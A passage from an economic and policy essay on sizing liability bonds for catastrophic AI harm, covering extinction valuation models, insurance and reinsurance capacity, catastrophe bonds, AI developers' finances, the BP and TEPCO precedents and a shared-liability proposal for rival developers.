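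| Critical level at 90% of average well-being | $21.9 quadrillion | $15 quintillion |
| Critical level at 110% of average well-being | $21.9 quadrillion | A gain of $15 quintillion |

The negative harm in the last row is an absurd basis for a bond, but nobody can rule it out by measurement, because c is a moral judgment and so is the level of well-being we assign to people millions of years from now. Some person-affecting views lead to a similar result because they count miserable future lives as bad but don't count happy ones as good. Southan (2022) notes that longtermists can avoid this dispute by arguing for making a large future population better off instead of larger, but that argument doesn't help in pricing extinction, since there would be no future population to make better off.

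### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Parfit's answer also depends on the 1% who survive. If they rebuild the population within a few centuries, the 99% war costs few future lives. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested this assumption with three models of how people decide how many children to have:

- **Natural resources limit the population.** This is the model of Thomas Malthus. When many people die, the survivors have more land each, can afford more children, and have them until the population is back to its old size.
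- **Social norms determine family size.** If half the population dies and the survivors have families of the usual size, the population stays at half of what it would have been.
- **Parents weigh children against other uses of time and money.** Economists call this the Barro-Becker model. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes children more affordable but also makes time away from work more costly. With standard assumptions, the population partly recovers if fewer than 13% of people die. After a larger loss, the eventual shortfall is proportionally greater than the initial one.

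A war also destroys factories and cities. If it kills half the people and destroys half the capital, each survivor has as much to work with as before, so wages and family sizes don't change. In most economic models of fertility, the population then stays at half what it would have been without the war.

If the 99% war permanently removed 99% of future people, it would cost $148.5 quintillion on the total view. Killing everyone would add only about $1.5 quintillion, so the difference between peace and the 99% war would be greater than the difference between that war and extinction, as most people think. A bond for a mass-casualty harm would then also have to include future lives.

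The same reasoning leads to an absurd result for small harms. If every death permanently lowers the population by the same proportion, one death today removes about 370,000 of the 3 quadrillion future people. At $50,000 each, a full-value bond for a delivery van that might kill one pedestrian would be about $18 billion. Alexandrie and Eden give a similar example in which a charity saves a life with $5,000 of bed nets and adds $40,000 of capital so that the extra person doesn't dilute everyone's wealth. Assuming 10²⁴ future lives, they calculate that each $100 creates 275 billion future lives, over 1,000 times as many as Greaves and MacAskill expected from spending on pandemics. They warn against taking the number literally.

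Alexandrie and Eden's result requires today's fertility patterns to hold for as long as humanity lasts. If land or energy limits the population even once in the next 50 million years, the shortfall from an earlier war disappears. They accept that this could happen, for instance because evolution favors people who want large families. Under the total view, how much worse extinction is than a 99% loss therefore depends on a forecast about recovery.

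### A dangerous future is a short one

Multiplying a number of lives by a price also ignores the chance that humanity dies out later anyway, a chance Stern allowed for in his discount rate. The philosopher Toby Ord built a simple model of this, and Thorstad (2023) turned it into an objection to the huge figures in *High risk, low reward*.

Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century and all those before it, so the expected future is worth

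v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The expected future is worth only 4v at a risk of 20% per century, but 999v at 0.1%. In the $150 quintillion example, 6 billion people are born each century, so v is $300 trillion. That makes the expected future worth $1.2 quadrillion at the higher risk and $300 quadrillion at the lower one. Someone who thinks humanity faces a 20% risk every century would therefore add only about 5% to the $22 quadrillion for people now alive. If they valued each future life at $2.7 million, they would add $65 quadrillion.

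Now suppose that a safety program cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out.

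Thorstad uses this result to argue against people who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. He also considers cases where later centuries are worth more than this one, since they may have more people with better lives. If value grows linearly, the tenth century from now is worth 10v, and if it grows quadratically, that century is worth 100v. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

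| Value of later centuries | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |

Growth raises the values, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. Lowering the risk in all centuries at once doesn't help much either. Permanently cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would be worth five-ninths of v, and cutting it by nine-tenths would be worth 45v.

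In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applied the point to published estimates. Bostrom had claimed that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶). He was treating survival now as survival for a billion years. If the risk is constant, it would have to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long.

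His other example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of what a $250 billion program against pandemics would achieve. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and one version of their model put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the program reduces risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. The program and its effect on pandemics are the same in each case, but the expected future in the last case is about 2,000 times shorter than they had assumed.

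*How bad would human extinction be?* (2023), by the research organization Rethink Priorities, extends Ord's model to 20 combinations of risk and growth. In some, the risk falls over time, and in others, value grows quickly at first and then levels off. The value of reducing risk was finite in all 20, and it depended heavily on how long the reduction lasted. A safety measure that governments abandon after ten years protects much less than one that lasts for centuries.

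A scenario with a minuscule probability can overshadow the rest even when all the values are finite, because a finite value can be arbitrarily large. Rethink Priorities is therefore wrong to infer from the finite values that this won't happen. In Thorstad's table, quadratic growth at a 0.2% risk is worth about 500,000 times as much as constant value, so that scenario would dominate the average even with a 0.1% chance.

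### A dangerous period followed by safety

Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a time of perils, in which a civilization acquires the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. If humanity gets through it, the risk becomes very low and the future is long after all.

With N dangerous centuries at risk r, followed by a permanent risk s, the expected future is worth

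(1 − (1 − r)ᴺ) × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ × v(1 − s)/s

The table uses a risk of 20% that later falls to 0.01%, and a v of $300 trillion.

| Length of the dangerous period | Expected future | In dollars | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 8,000v | $2.4 quintillion | 200v |
| 5 centuries | 3,300v | $980 quadrillion | 82v |
| 20 centuries | 120v | $36 quadrillion | 3v |
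| Forever | 4v | $1.2 quadrillion | 0.1v |

If the dangerous period is short, the longtermists' conclusion that reducing risk now is enormously valuable holds again. Bonds would also have to be much larger. Suppose a company's project adds 0.1 percentage points to this century's risk. The expected harm is $1.5 trillion if the danger lasts forever, but $3 quadrillion if it ends with this century.

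Thorstad accepts that this is the best way to combine a high present risk with an astronomical value for reducing it, but he doubts that the risk will fall so far. New technology can protect people from old dangers, as Greaves and MacAskill note, but it also creates new ones. Rethink Priorities allows for these new dangers with what it calls great filters, several dangerous periods separated by safer ones. That is more plausible than a single dangerous period because the present one need not be the last, but each further period shortens the expected future.

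The later risk matters as much as how long the danger lasts. If that risk falls to 0.1% per century instead of 0.01%, the $2.4 quintillion in the first row becomes $240 quadrillion. To include future people in H, a regulator would have to choose between those two risks for centuries that begin after everyone now alive has died.

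## How much loss insurers and reinsurers can absorb

A company that can't post a large bond from its own funds could pay an insurer to guarantee one, or a regulator could accept liability insurance instead. Either way, victims can collect no more than the capital behind the promise. If an insurer with $10 billion guarantees a $1 trillion bond, they can collect at most $10 billion.

### Premiums, surplus and reinsurance

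An insurer collects premiums from many clients and pays claims to a few. The premiums cover the claims it expects, along with its costs and profit. If claims exceed what the premiums can cover, the insurer pays the rest from its surplus, which is its assets minus its liabilities. Those liabilities include what it still owes for past accidents, so money set aside to pay them isn't available for a new disaster.

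Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a policy limit (the most it will pay) of $1 million and a 1% chance of a claim for the full limit this year. The insurer expects 100 claims, or $100 million, and charges enough to cover them. If the claims are independent of each other, there will be 127 or more in only about one year in 200, so a surplus of about $27 million is enough in almost every year. The policy limits add up to $10 billion, roughly 370 times the surplus, but this is sound business because the clients will practically never all claim at once.

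Now suppose that all 10,000 clients use the same AI model, and that the 1% is the chance of a defect that triggers every policy. Expected claims are still $100 million, but the insurer will owe either nothing or $10 billion. It would need a surplus of $9.9 billion to pay every claim. Losses from AI agents could resemble this case, since Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on.

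Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. An insurer might pay the first $20 million of losses from a storm and pass the next $80 million to reinsurers. Reinsurers can take on such losses because they cover both hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan, which rarely strike in the same year. Reinsurance brings in other companies' capital but doesn't reduce the loss. Spreading risk across regions doesn't help much if one event hits every region at once, as a fault in a widely used AI model could.

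### The 1-in-200-year standard

The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 outcomes over the next year. American regulators set minimum capital with a formula that adds up charges for different kinds of risk. Many insurers hold more than the minimum.

An insurer that only just meets a 1-in-200 standard every year has about a 10% chance of losing more than its capital at some point in 20 years. The standard does not limit how far the loss can exceed the capital.

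The cutoff matters most for rare, enormous losses. In the shared-model example, the defect has a 1% yearly chance, which is above the 0.5% cutoff, so the insurer has to hold capital against the whole $10 billion. If the chance were 0.4%, the insurer could meet the standard without holding any capital against the defect, but in one year out of 250 it could pay almost none of its claims. Nobody can tell a 0.4% chance from a 1% chance for a harm that has never happened. Regulators can add stress tests for disasters rarer than the cutoff, but they would need to know which ones to test for.

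### Total capital

Cristian Trout, who later led the report on insuring AI agents, estimated how much insurance anyone can buy in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The paper puts the surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability but not life or health, at about $1.1 trillion. The insurance broker Aon gives a worldwide total for reinsurers' capital, which Jimenez-Sanchez (2026) breaks down in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*. Gallagher Re, a rival broker, gives a lower total in its *Reinsurance market report results for half year 2026* (2026).

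| Capital | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus of US property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | 2023 |
| Global reinsurance capital, Aon | $800 billion | June 2026 |
| Part of Aon's total that is alternative capital | $144.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Global reinsurance capital, Gallagher Re | $688 billion | Mid-2026 |

Alternative capital comes from outside investors, such as pension funds and hedge funds, who take on insurance risk directly. Catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a defined disaster, are one form of it. The two brokers also report different growth. Aon's total rose by $15 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Reinsurance News, while Gallagher Re's rose by 5%, or about $33 billion.

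Adding the American surplus to Aon's total gives $1.9 trillion. This sum counts some money twice, because American reinsurers belong to both groups, and it leaves out primary insurers in other countries. It also overstates what a new kind of bond could draw on, since this capital already backs policies covering storms, fires and car accidents. Each insurer owes money only on its own policies, so a company with no AI clients would owe nothing for an AI disaster. Insurers also keep part of their surplus in shares and other investments, which could lose value in the same disaster.

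The limits on all American property and casualty policies come to far more than the surplus. Trout estimates them from yearly premiums of about $0.9 trillion, assuming that clients pay 2% to 3% of their coverage each year:

- At 3%: $0.9 trillion ÷ 0.03 = $30 trillion.
- At 2%: $0.9 trillion ÷ 0.02 = $45 trillion.

This is 27 to 41 times the surplus. Yet Trout also doubts that total limits are more than ten times the surplus, which would put them at $11 trillion or less. For that to be true, clients would have to pay at least 8% of their coverage each year. He gives no evidence for the 2% to 3%, so the total based on it is a rough guess. Insurers couldn't pay either total if every policy came due at once.

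### What the market will put behind one event

S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* reports that natural disasters cost insurers more than $100 billion in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. The average for 2015 to 2024 was $127 billion. In 2025, severe American thunderstorms cost insurers about $50 billion and California wildfires $40 billion, but the reinsurers that S&P follows stayed within their catastrophe budgets. Insurers therefore largely expect losses on this scale, and premiums pay for much of them.

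Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was the costliest single event for insurers, at roughly $100 billion in today's prices. Insurers could pay for it because the loss was spread over a very large number of policies from many companies. An equally large disaster that led to claims against one AI developer would fall on far fewer insurers.

Insurers may also stop selling coverage long before they run out of capital, as they did for terrorism after September 11, 2001. The industry could pay for the property destroyed that day, which Trout and colleagues value at about $42 billion in 2026 dollars. If a regulator relied on insurance instead of bonds, companies could be unable to insure against a second AI disaster after the first.

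### What the market will put behind one client

A single client can buy coverage equal to only a small fraction of the industry's capital. Trout finds that the largest property and casualty policies, for clients such as airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several, for a total in the low tens of billions, and he is certain that no company has more than $20 billion. He regards this as the limit of commercial insurability, an informed judgment based on a few examples from aviation and nuclear power.

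The ceiling is plausible because an insurer that wants to survive any single claim will commit only a small part of its surplus to one client. If every American property and casualty insurer risked 1% of its surplus on the same company, that company would have $11 billion of coverage. Trout's $20 billion would take about 1.8%. A company's policies may also cover different kinds of loss, which would leave less than their combined total for any one disaster.

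Trout and colleagues reach a similar figure for AI. They expect catastrophes costing the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They think governments would have to provide most of the money for larger losses.

### AI risks in ordinary policies

A business whose AI agent injures someone or leaks its customers' data may already be covered by a policy that never mentions AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story from October 2026, cites an estimate by Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent. Silent coverage increases what insurers may owe without increasing their surplus, and they have mostly not charged for it. Insurers may also lose disputes over it, because courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favor.

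Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, a part of Verisk, writes standard wording for American insurers. According to the law firm Fenwick, in January 2026 it introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, the basic coverage that businesses carry against injuring others. The definition covers any system that is trained on data and can create text, images or code, so it includes agents built on language models. Verisk is also considering a separate exclusion for agents. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

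The head of the brokerage business at Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that these exclusions would increase uncertainty and disputes, and that Marsh would recommend other insurers to its clients. Marsh acts for the businesses that buy insurance, so it has a reason to resist any loss of coverage.

The new exclusions probably change little for catastrophes, because older ones already rule out coverage for much of the worst harm. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The infrastructure exclusion could apply if an AI agent shut down a power grid.

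Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people it harms. In Trout's example, a technology company has a limit of $5 million per claim and suffers a data breach that affects 100,000 customers. If the customers file 50 lawsuits, the insurer still pays no more than $5 million in total. The parties can dispute what counts as a single event. After September 11, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. For AI, insurers have not yet settled whether thousands of similar errors caused by one flawed dataset would count as one loss.

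### Insurance sold specifically for AI

Standalone AI policies have low limits, ranging from $2 million to $50 million according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Armilla AI (2026), which sells such policies through Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million per organization. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, one four-hundredth of Trout's ceiling.

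The largest developers can get more coverage by combining policies. In *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, Criddle and Harris (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. He was more worried about a failure in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once.

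Developers want much more than this. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that the biggest AI companies are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of coverage, but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in describing his product as scarce, but the head of Marsh's brokerage business also says that there is too little capacity. He adds that this is changing.

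Anthropic gives investors a similar warning in its October 2026 filing to go public. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company as saying that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophic AI incident. This is weak evidence on its own, because companies routinely list every risk they can think of in such filings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that risks take up nearly a third of this one.

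Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover even a much smaller loss, the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). EconoFact finds it unclear how much of the settlement Anthropic is paying from its own funds. The shortfall may reflect limits on what its policies covered as well as on how much insurance it could buy, but a regulator who relied on insurance would face both limits.

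### Limits in the billions by 2030

Trout and colleagues (July 2026) think businesses could buy AI coverage with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers work together to pool incident data, model catastrophes, agree on policy wording and test AI systems directly. Even $1 billion would be 20 times the limit of the largest standalone policy now on sale. Insurers normally start with low limits and raise them as they collect claims data. Trout and colleagues doubt this will work for AI, because the systems change so fast that the data will be out of date before insurers can use it.

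Trout and his co-authors also have a commercial interest in the forecast. He and three of the others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes a certification standard for AI agents and would gain from a larger market. Others work for insurers and brokers, including QBE, Generali and Aon. The forecast could still be right, but the report doesn't estimate how likely insurers are to cooperate as it recommends.

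More importantly, the forecast is about businesses that use AI agents, and the billions it predicts might not be available for a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures in the underlying models for now, because these could hit thousands of clients at once. They suggest separate arrangements for catastrophes, including a mutual insurer owned by the developers. A mutual could make developers check each other's safety practices, but much of its capital would presumably come from the developers themselves, so it would add little to what they could post directly.

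### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Investors outside the insurance industry could also provide capital by buying catastrophe bonds. The investors, rather than the party that might cause harm, put up the money, and a separate company holds it in safe assets. An insurer or AI developer pays the investors each year for taking the risk. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money goes toward the losses. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends.

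The full sum is in the account before any harm occurs, so there is no gap between policy limits and the capital available to pay them. But because investors lose the money if harm occurs, the bond weakens the developer's motive to take care, as insurance can, unless the developer's yearly payments depend on how safe it is.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that a first issue could be about $350 million to $500 million. It assumes that five developers each pay about $10 million a year and that investors require 10% to 14% a year on the money they put at risk. The estimate is the developers' combined $50 million divided by those rates. The other rows below apply the same rates to larger payments.

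| Yearly payment per developer | Total from five developers | Capital if investors require 14% | Capital if investors require 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $50 million | $357 million | $500 million |
| $100 million | $500 million | $3.6 billion | $5 billion |
| $500 million | $2.5 billion | $18 billion | $25 billion |

The $10 million is a guess at what developers might tolerate, given that they already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. It isn't based on an estimate of the harm. If the five developers shared the first issue equally, each would have $70 million to $100 million of coverage, less than OpenAI reportedly already has.

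According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators required such coverage and investors came to trust it. To reach $20 billion, each developer would have to pay $400 million to $560 million a year, even if investors didn't demand a higher rate for a larger issue. They might well demand one, because natural disasters have little effect on financial markets, whereas a serious AI disaster would probably push down technology share prices. Investors who own those shares would then lose money on both the shares and the bonds.

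## How much loss companies and states can absorb

A developer that posts a bond from its own funds doesn't need an insurer, and the richest developers have far more money than the $20 billion or so that insurers will cover for one client. How much more depends on how one measures a company's ability to pay.

### Four measures of a company's capacity

- **Cash** includes securities that the company can sell within days. It is the only one of the four that could go into escrow tomorrow.
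- **Net assets** are everything the company owns minus everything it owes, which for an insurer is its surplus. They include data centers and chips, which might sell for much less in a hurry.
- **Yearly profit** is what the company could pay each year without shrinking. It matters if the company can build up a bond over time or pay damages in installments.
- **Market value** is the share price times the number of shares. It reflects the profits that investors expect in all future years, so it can be many times net assets.

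The first four rows below come from the companies' accounts and share prices at the end of 2025. The last two are from 2026, and an asterisk marks figures from unnamed sources.

| Company | Cash | Net assets | Profit | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127 billion | $415 billion | $132 billion | $3.8 trillion |
| Amazon | $123 billion | $411 billion | $78 billion | $2.5 trillion |
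| Microsoft | $89 billion | $391 billion | $119 billion | $3.6 trillion |
| Meta | $82 billion | $217 billion | $60 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Anthropic | $132 billion (June) | – | Operating loss of $0.7 billion, first half | $1.75 trillion (November) |
| OpenAI | Unpublished | Unpublished | Operating loss of $10.9 billion, third quarter* | $1.25 trillion (November)* |

Anthropic's cash figure comes from the filing for its stock market listing, as reported in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June. Alphabet, Google's parent, therefore held more than $132 billion at that point, and the other three big companies held less.

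Anthropic then went public in November. It received about $79.4 billion from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and another $26 billion from a private placement, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If it had spent none of its earlier cash, it would now have about $237 billion.

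Profit can be as poor a guide as market value to how much a company can pay. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), $72.4 billion of this came from notes that investors can swap for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and under accounting rules the company records that increase as a loss. The operating loss in the table, which excludes this charge, is a better guide to what Anthropic can pay.

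OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) says that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, but OpenAI doesn't publish how much of it is left. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a source who saw the figures and puts operating losses at $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that the autumn funding round raised $15 billion, which would cover about four months of losses at the third-quarter rate.

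### Why victims can't collect market value

A company can turn its market value into cash only by selling shares, and after a disaster investors will pay much less for them. Let V be the company's value beforehand and f the fraction that investors write off because customers leave or governments ban its products. New investors would then put in at most

(1 − f)V

to pay the damages, and the old owners would have nothing left. For a developer worth $1.75 trillion, that is $875 billion if f is 50% and $350 billion if f is 80%. An AI developer should expect a high f after a catastrophe, because the product that caused the harm is also the source of most of its income.

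Share prices are unstable even without a disaster. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at just over $97. At the opening valuation of about $2 trillion, that fall erased around $260 billion, more than all of Anthropic's cash.

Investors also won't buy unlimited amounts of new shares. Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO was the largest ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and it covered only about 5% of the company. OpenAI reportedly cut its autumn target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investor demand. A developer trying to raise $500 billion for damages would need about six times the record, when those damages would probably make investors less willing to buy.

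For the same reason, a regulator shouldn't accept a developer's own shares as a bond. The shares would lose most of their value in the same event that makes the developer forfeit them.

Market value is a better guide to deterrence. Owners who could lose $1.75 trillion have a strong reason to avoid a disaster, even if victims could never collect that much. Trout criticizes the standard judgment-proof model for counting only a company's current assets and ignoring its future profits, the privileges it would lose in bankruptcy and everything its managers value besides money. These potential losses help deter disasters even without a bond, but owners are still indifferent between a disaster that destroys the company and one ten times worse.

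### Other creditors

Anthropic has also committed up to $807 billion to contracts for computing power and other infrastructure, according to a New York Times tally cited by Muppidi and Hirsch. It can cancel some of these, including a SpaceX lease that it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the hardware arrives. Anthropic's $237 billion would pay for a little over two years of that.

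In a bankruptcy, creditors without security over particular assets generally share what is left in proportion to their claims. Suppose a developer has $240 billion and owes $400 billion to its victims and another $400 billion to its suppliers. Everyone gets 30 cents on the dollar, so the victims collect $120 billion. If the developer had posted $120 billion of its money as a bond beforehand, the victims would take the whole bond first, then share the other $120 billion with the suppliers, collecting about $169 billion in total.

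A bond can therefore help victims even when it doesn't increase the developer's total assets. It does so at the expense of the developer's suppliers, who would presumably respond by charging more or asking for security of their own.

### Trout's $20 billion test

In his 2025 paper, Trout used mid-2025 finances to assess whether each kind of developer could pay a sudden $20 billion liability, about the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought the liability would probably bankrupt smaller companies such as Mistral, Cohere and Imbue, whose value lay mostly in software and in staff who could leave.

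Three companies fell in between. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, with revenue of about $2 billion a year, and could have paid only by raising more money from investors. OpenAI was worth $300 billion, but Trout couldn't tell whether its backers would rescue it or try to sell their shares. Elon Musk's xAI looked safer because Musk was worth about $374 billion and the company controlled a large supercomputer.

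Much of this has changed. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion from cash and have more than $200 billion left. OpenAI could probably pay too, although the sum is nearly as much as it lost in its last two reported quarters. xAI has merged with SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. A smaller developer could still be unable to pay. Nairametrics reported in October that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was close to completing a $12 billion funding round, which on its own would cover only 60% of the $20 billion.

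Trout expected the startups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, and Anthropic shows how quickly a company can move from one group to the other. If a regulator exempted rich developers from posting a bond, it would have to check their finances at least every quarter.

Whether a company could pay also depends on the size of the liability. Alphabet, Amazon and Anthropic could still pay $100 billion in damages from cash, but $500 billion would exceed the net assets of all four older companies and be more than twice Anthropic's cash.

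Trout was surprised to conclude that being judgment-proof is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and he thinks the race for market share matters more. His view fits the arithmetic for small bonds, since a 1% yearly chance of losing $20 billion has an expected cost of $200 million a year, which is about one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. But his example doesn't show how the same executives would respond to a much larger bond that they could lose for a single breach, because a company keeps the cash it is required to hold if nothing goes wrong, and could lose that cash in a lawsuit even without the requirement.

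### Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima

The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows what can happen to a company that faces an enormous bill. In April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig killed 11 workers, and a well operated by BP leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP's market value fell from roughly $190 billion to $85 billion in about ten weeks. In June, BP agreed to pay $20 billion over three and a half years into a trust for claims, in effect posting a bond after the harm. It also suspended its dividend and sold oil fields and other assets.

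By 2018, BP estimated that the Deepwater Horizon spill had cost it about $65 billion before tax. That was almost two-thirds of its net assets before the spill, nearly eight times its cash at the time, and four years of profit at the 2009 level. BP survived because it could spread the payments over many years while its other wells kept producing oil. Its $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five states in 2016 gave it up to 18 years to pay. BP couldn't have posted $65 billion in cash in 2009 without selling much of the company.

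Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. TEPCO's share price fell more than 80% within a month. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated that compensation, cleanup and dismantling would cost a total of ¥21.5 trillion (about $190 billion at the time), and it has since raised the estimate. TEPCO's net assets a year before the accident were about ¥2.5 trillion.

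The Japanese state took over TEPCO in 2012, paying ¥1 trillion for a majority of the voting rights. It also set up a public fund to advance the money for compensation, which TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies repay through yearly contributions. TEPCO still exists and victims have received large payments, but only because the government supported the company.

TEPCO's bill was more than eight times its net assets, while BP's bill was less than its net assets. TEPCO's remaining business also suffered much more than BP's, because its other reactors stayed shut for over a decade and it had to buy fuel to generate the power they had supplied. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe would be in a position closer to TEPCO's, because regulators would probably shut down its similar models too.

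### Making rivals pay the remainder

Japan's other nuclear companies began contributing after the accident. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes setting up a similar arrangement for AI developers in advance. If one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. He borrows the idea from American state guaranty associations, which make healthy insurers pay the claims of one that has failed.

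Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a regulator could estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. By default, the other companies would pay only after the responsible company had exhausted its funds. Friedman thinks this might sometimes be a mistake, for instance if the failing company was close to a breakthrough in safety, so he also considers triggering their payments at a fixed dollar amount or letting an official decide. Their payments could then be loans that the responsible company has to repay.

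Suppose Anthropic caused the catastrophe and used up its $237 billion. The table shows what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could add under different limits, using the end-of-2025 figures. It leaves out OpenAI, which doesn't publish its accounts.

| Limit on the other four companies | They add | Total with Anthropic's $237 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of one year's revenue | $32 billion | $269 billion |
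| One year's profit | $390 billion | $627 billion |
| All their cash | $421 billion | $658 billion |
| All their net assets | $1.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

The first row is closest to Friedman's model, because American states typically limit what a guaranty association can collect from an insurer each year to about 1% or 2% of the insurer's premiums. That row would add only 14% in the first year. The total in the last row is seven times as large, but collecting it would bankrupt every company in the group.

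Even that total is too high, because the companies' finances are connected. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Google and Microsoft bought shares in its private placement. If Anthropic failed, their stakes would lose value and they would lose a large customer, just when they had to compensate its victims. A catastrophe would probably also lead to restrictions on their AI products.

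The proposal's effect on safety is less direct than its effect on compensation. The company that causes the harm loses everything it has with or without the scheme, so its own reason to take care doesn't change. The new incentive falls on its rivals. If a rival owes 25% of the remainder and there is a 1% yearly chance that Anthropic causes $1 trillion of damage, the rival's expected cost is

0.01 × 0.25 × ($1,000 billion − $237 billion) = $1.9 billion a year

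It would be worth about $950 million a year to that rival to halve the chance.

Friedman expects rivals to respond by monitoring each other, agreeing on safety practices, sharing tools that detect dangerous behavior or setting up a joint insurer like those created by large American law firms. They would need to see inside each other's companies, which competitors don't normally allow. He also suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law. Amazon and Google have some influence over Anthropic as its suppliers and investors, but it is harder to see what Meta could do about OpenAI.

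Friedman's formula for riskiness is also weak. Computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is, so a company could lower its share by shrinking but not by being more careful. To reward safety practices, a regulator would need some way to measure them. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts finding companies liable. Because nobody posts money in advance, the victims also still depend on the rivals being solvent when payment is due.

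### What a state can raise

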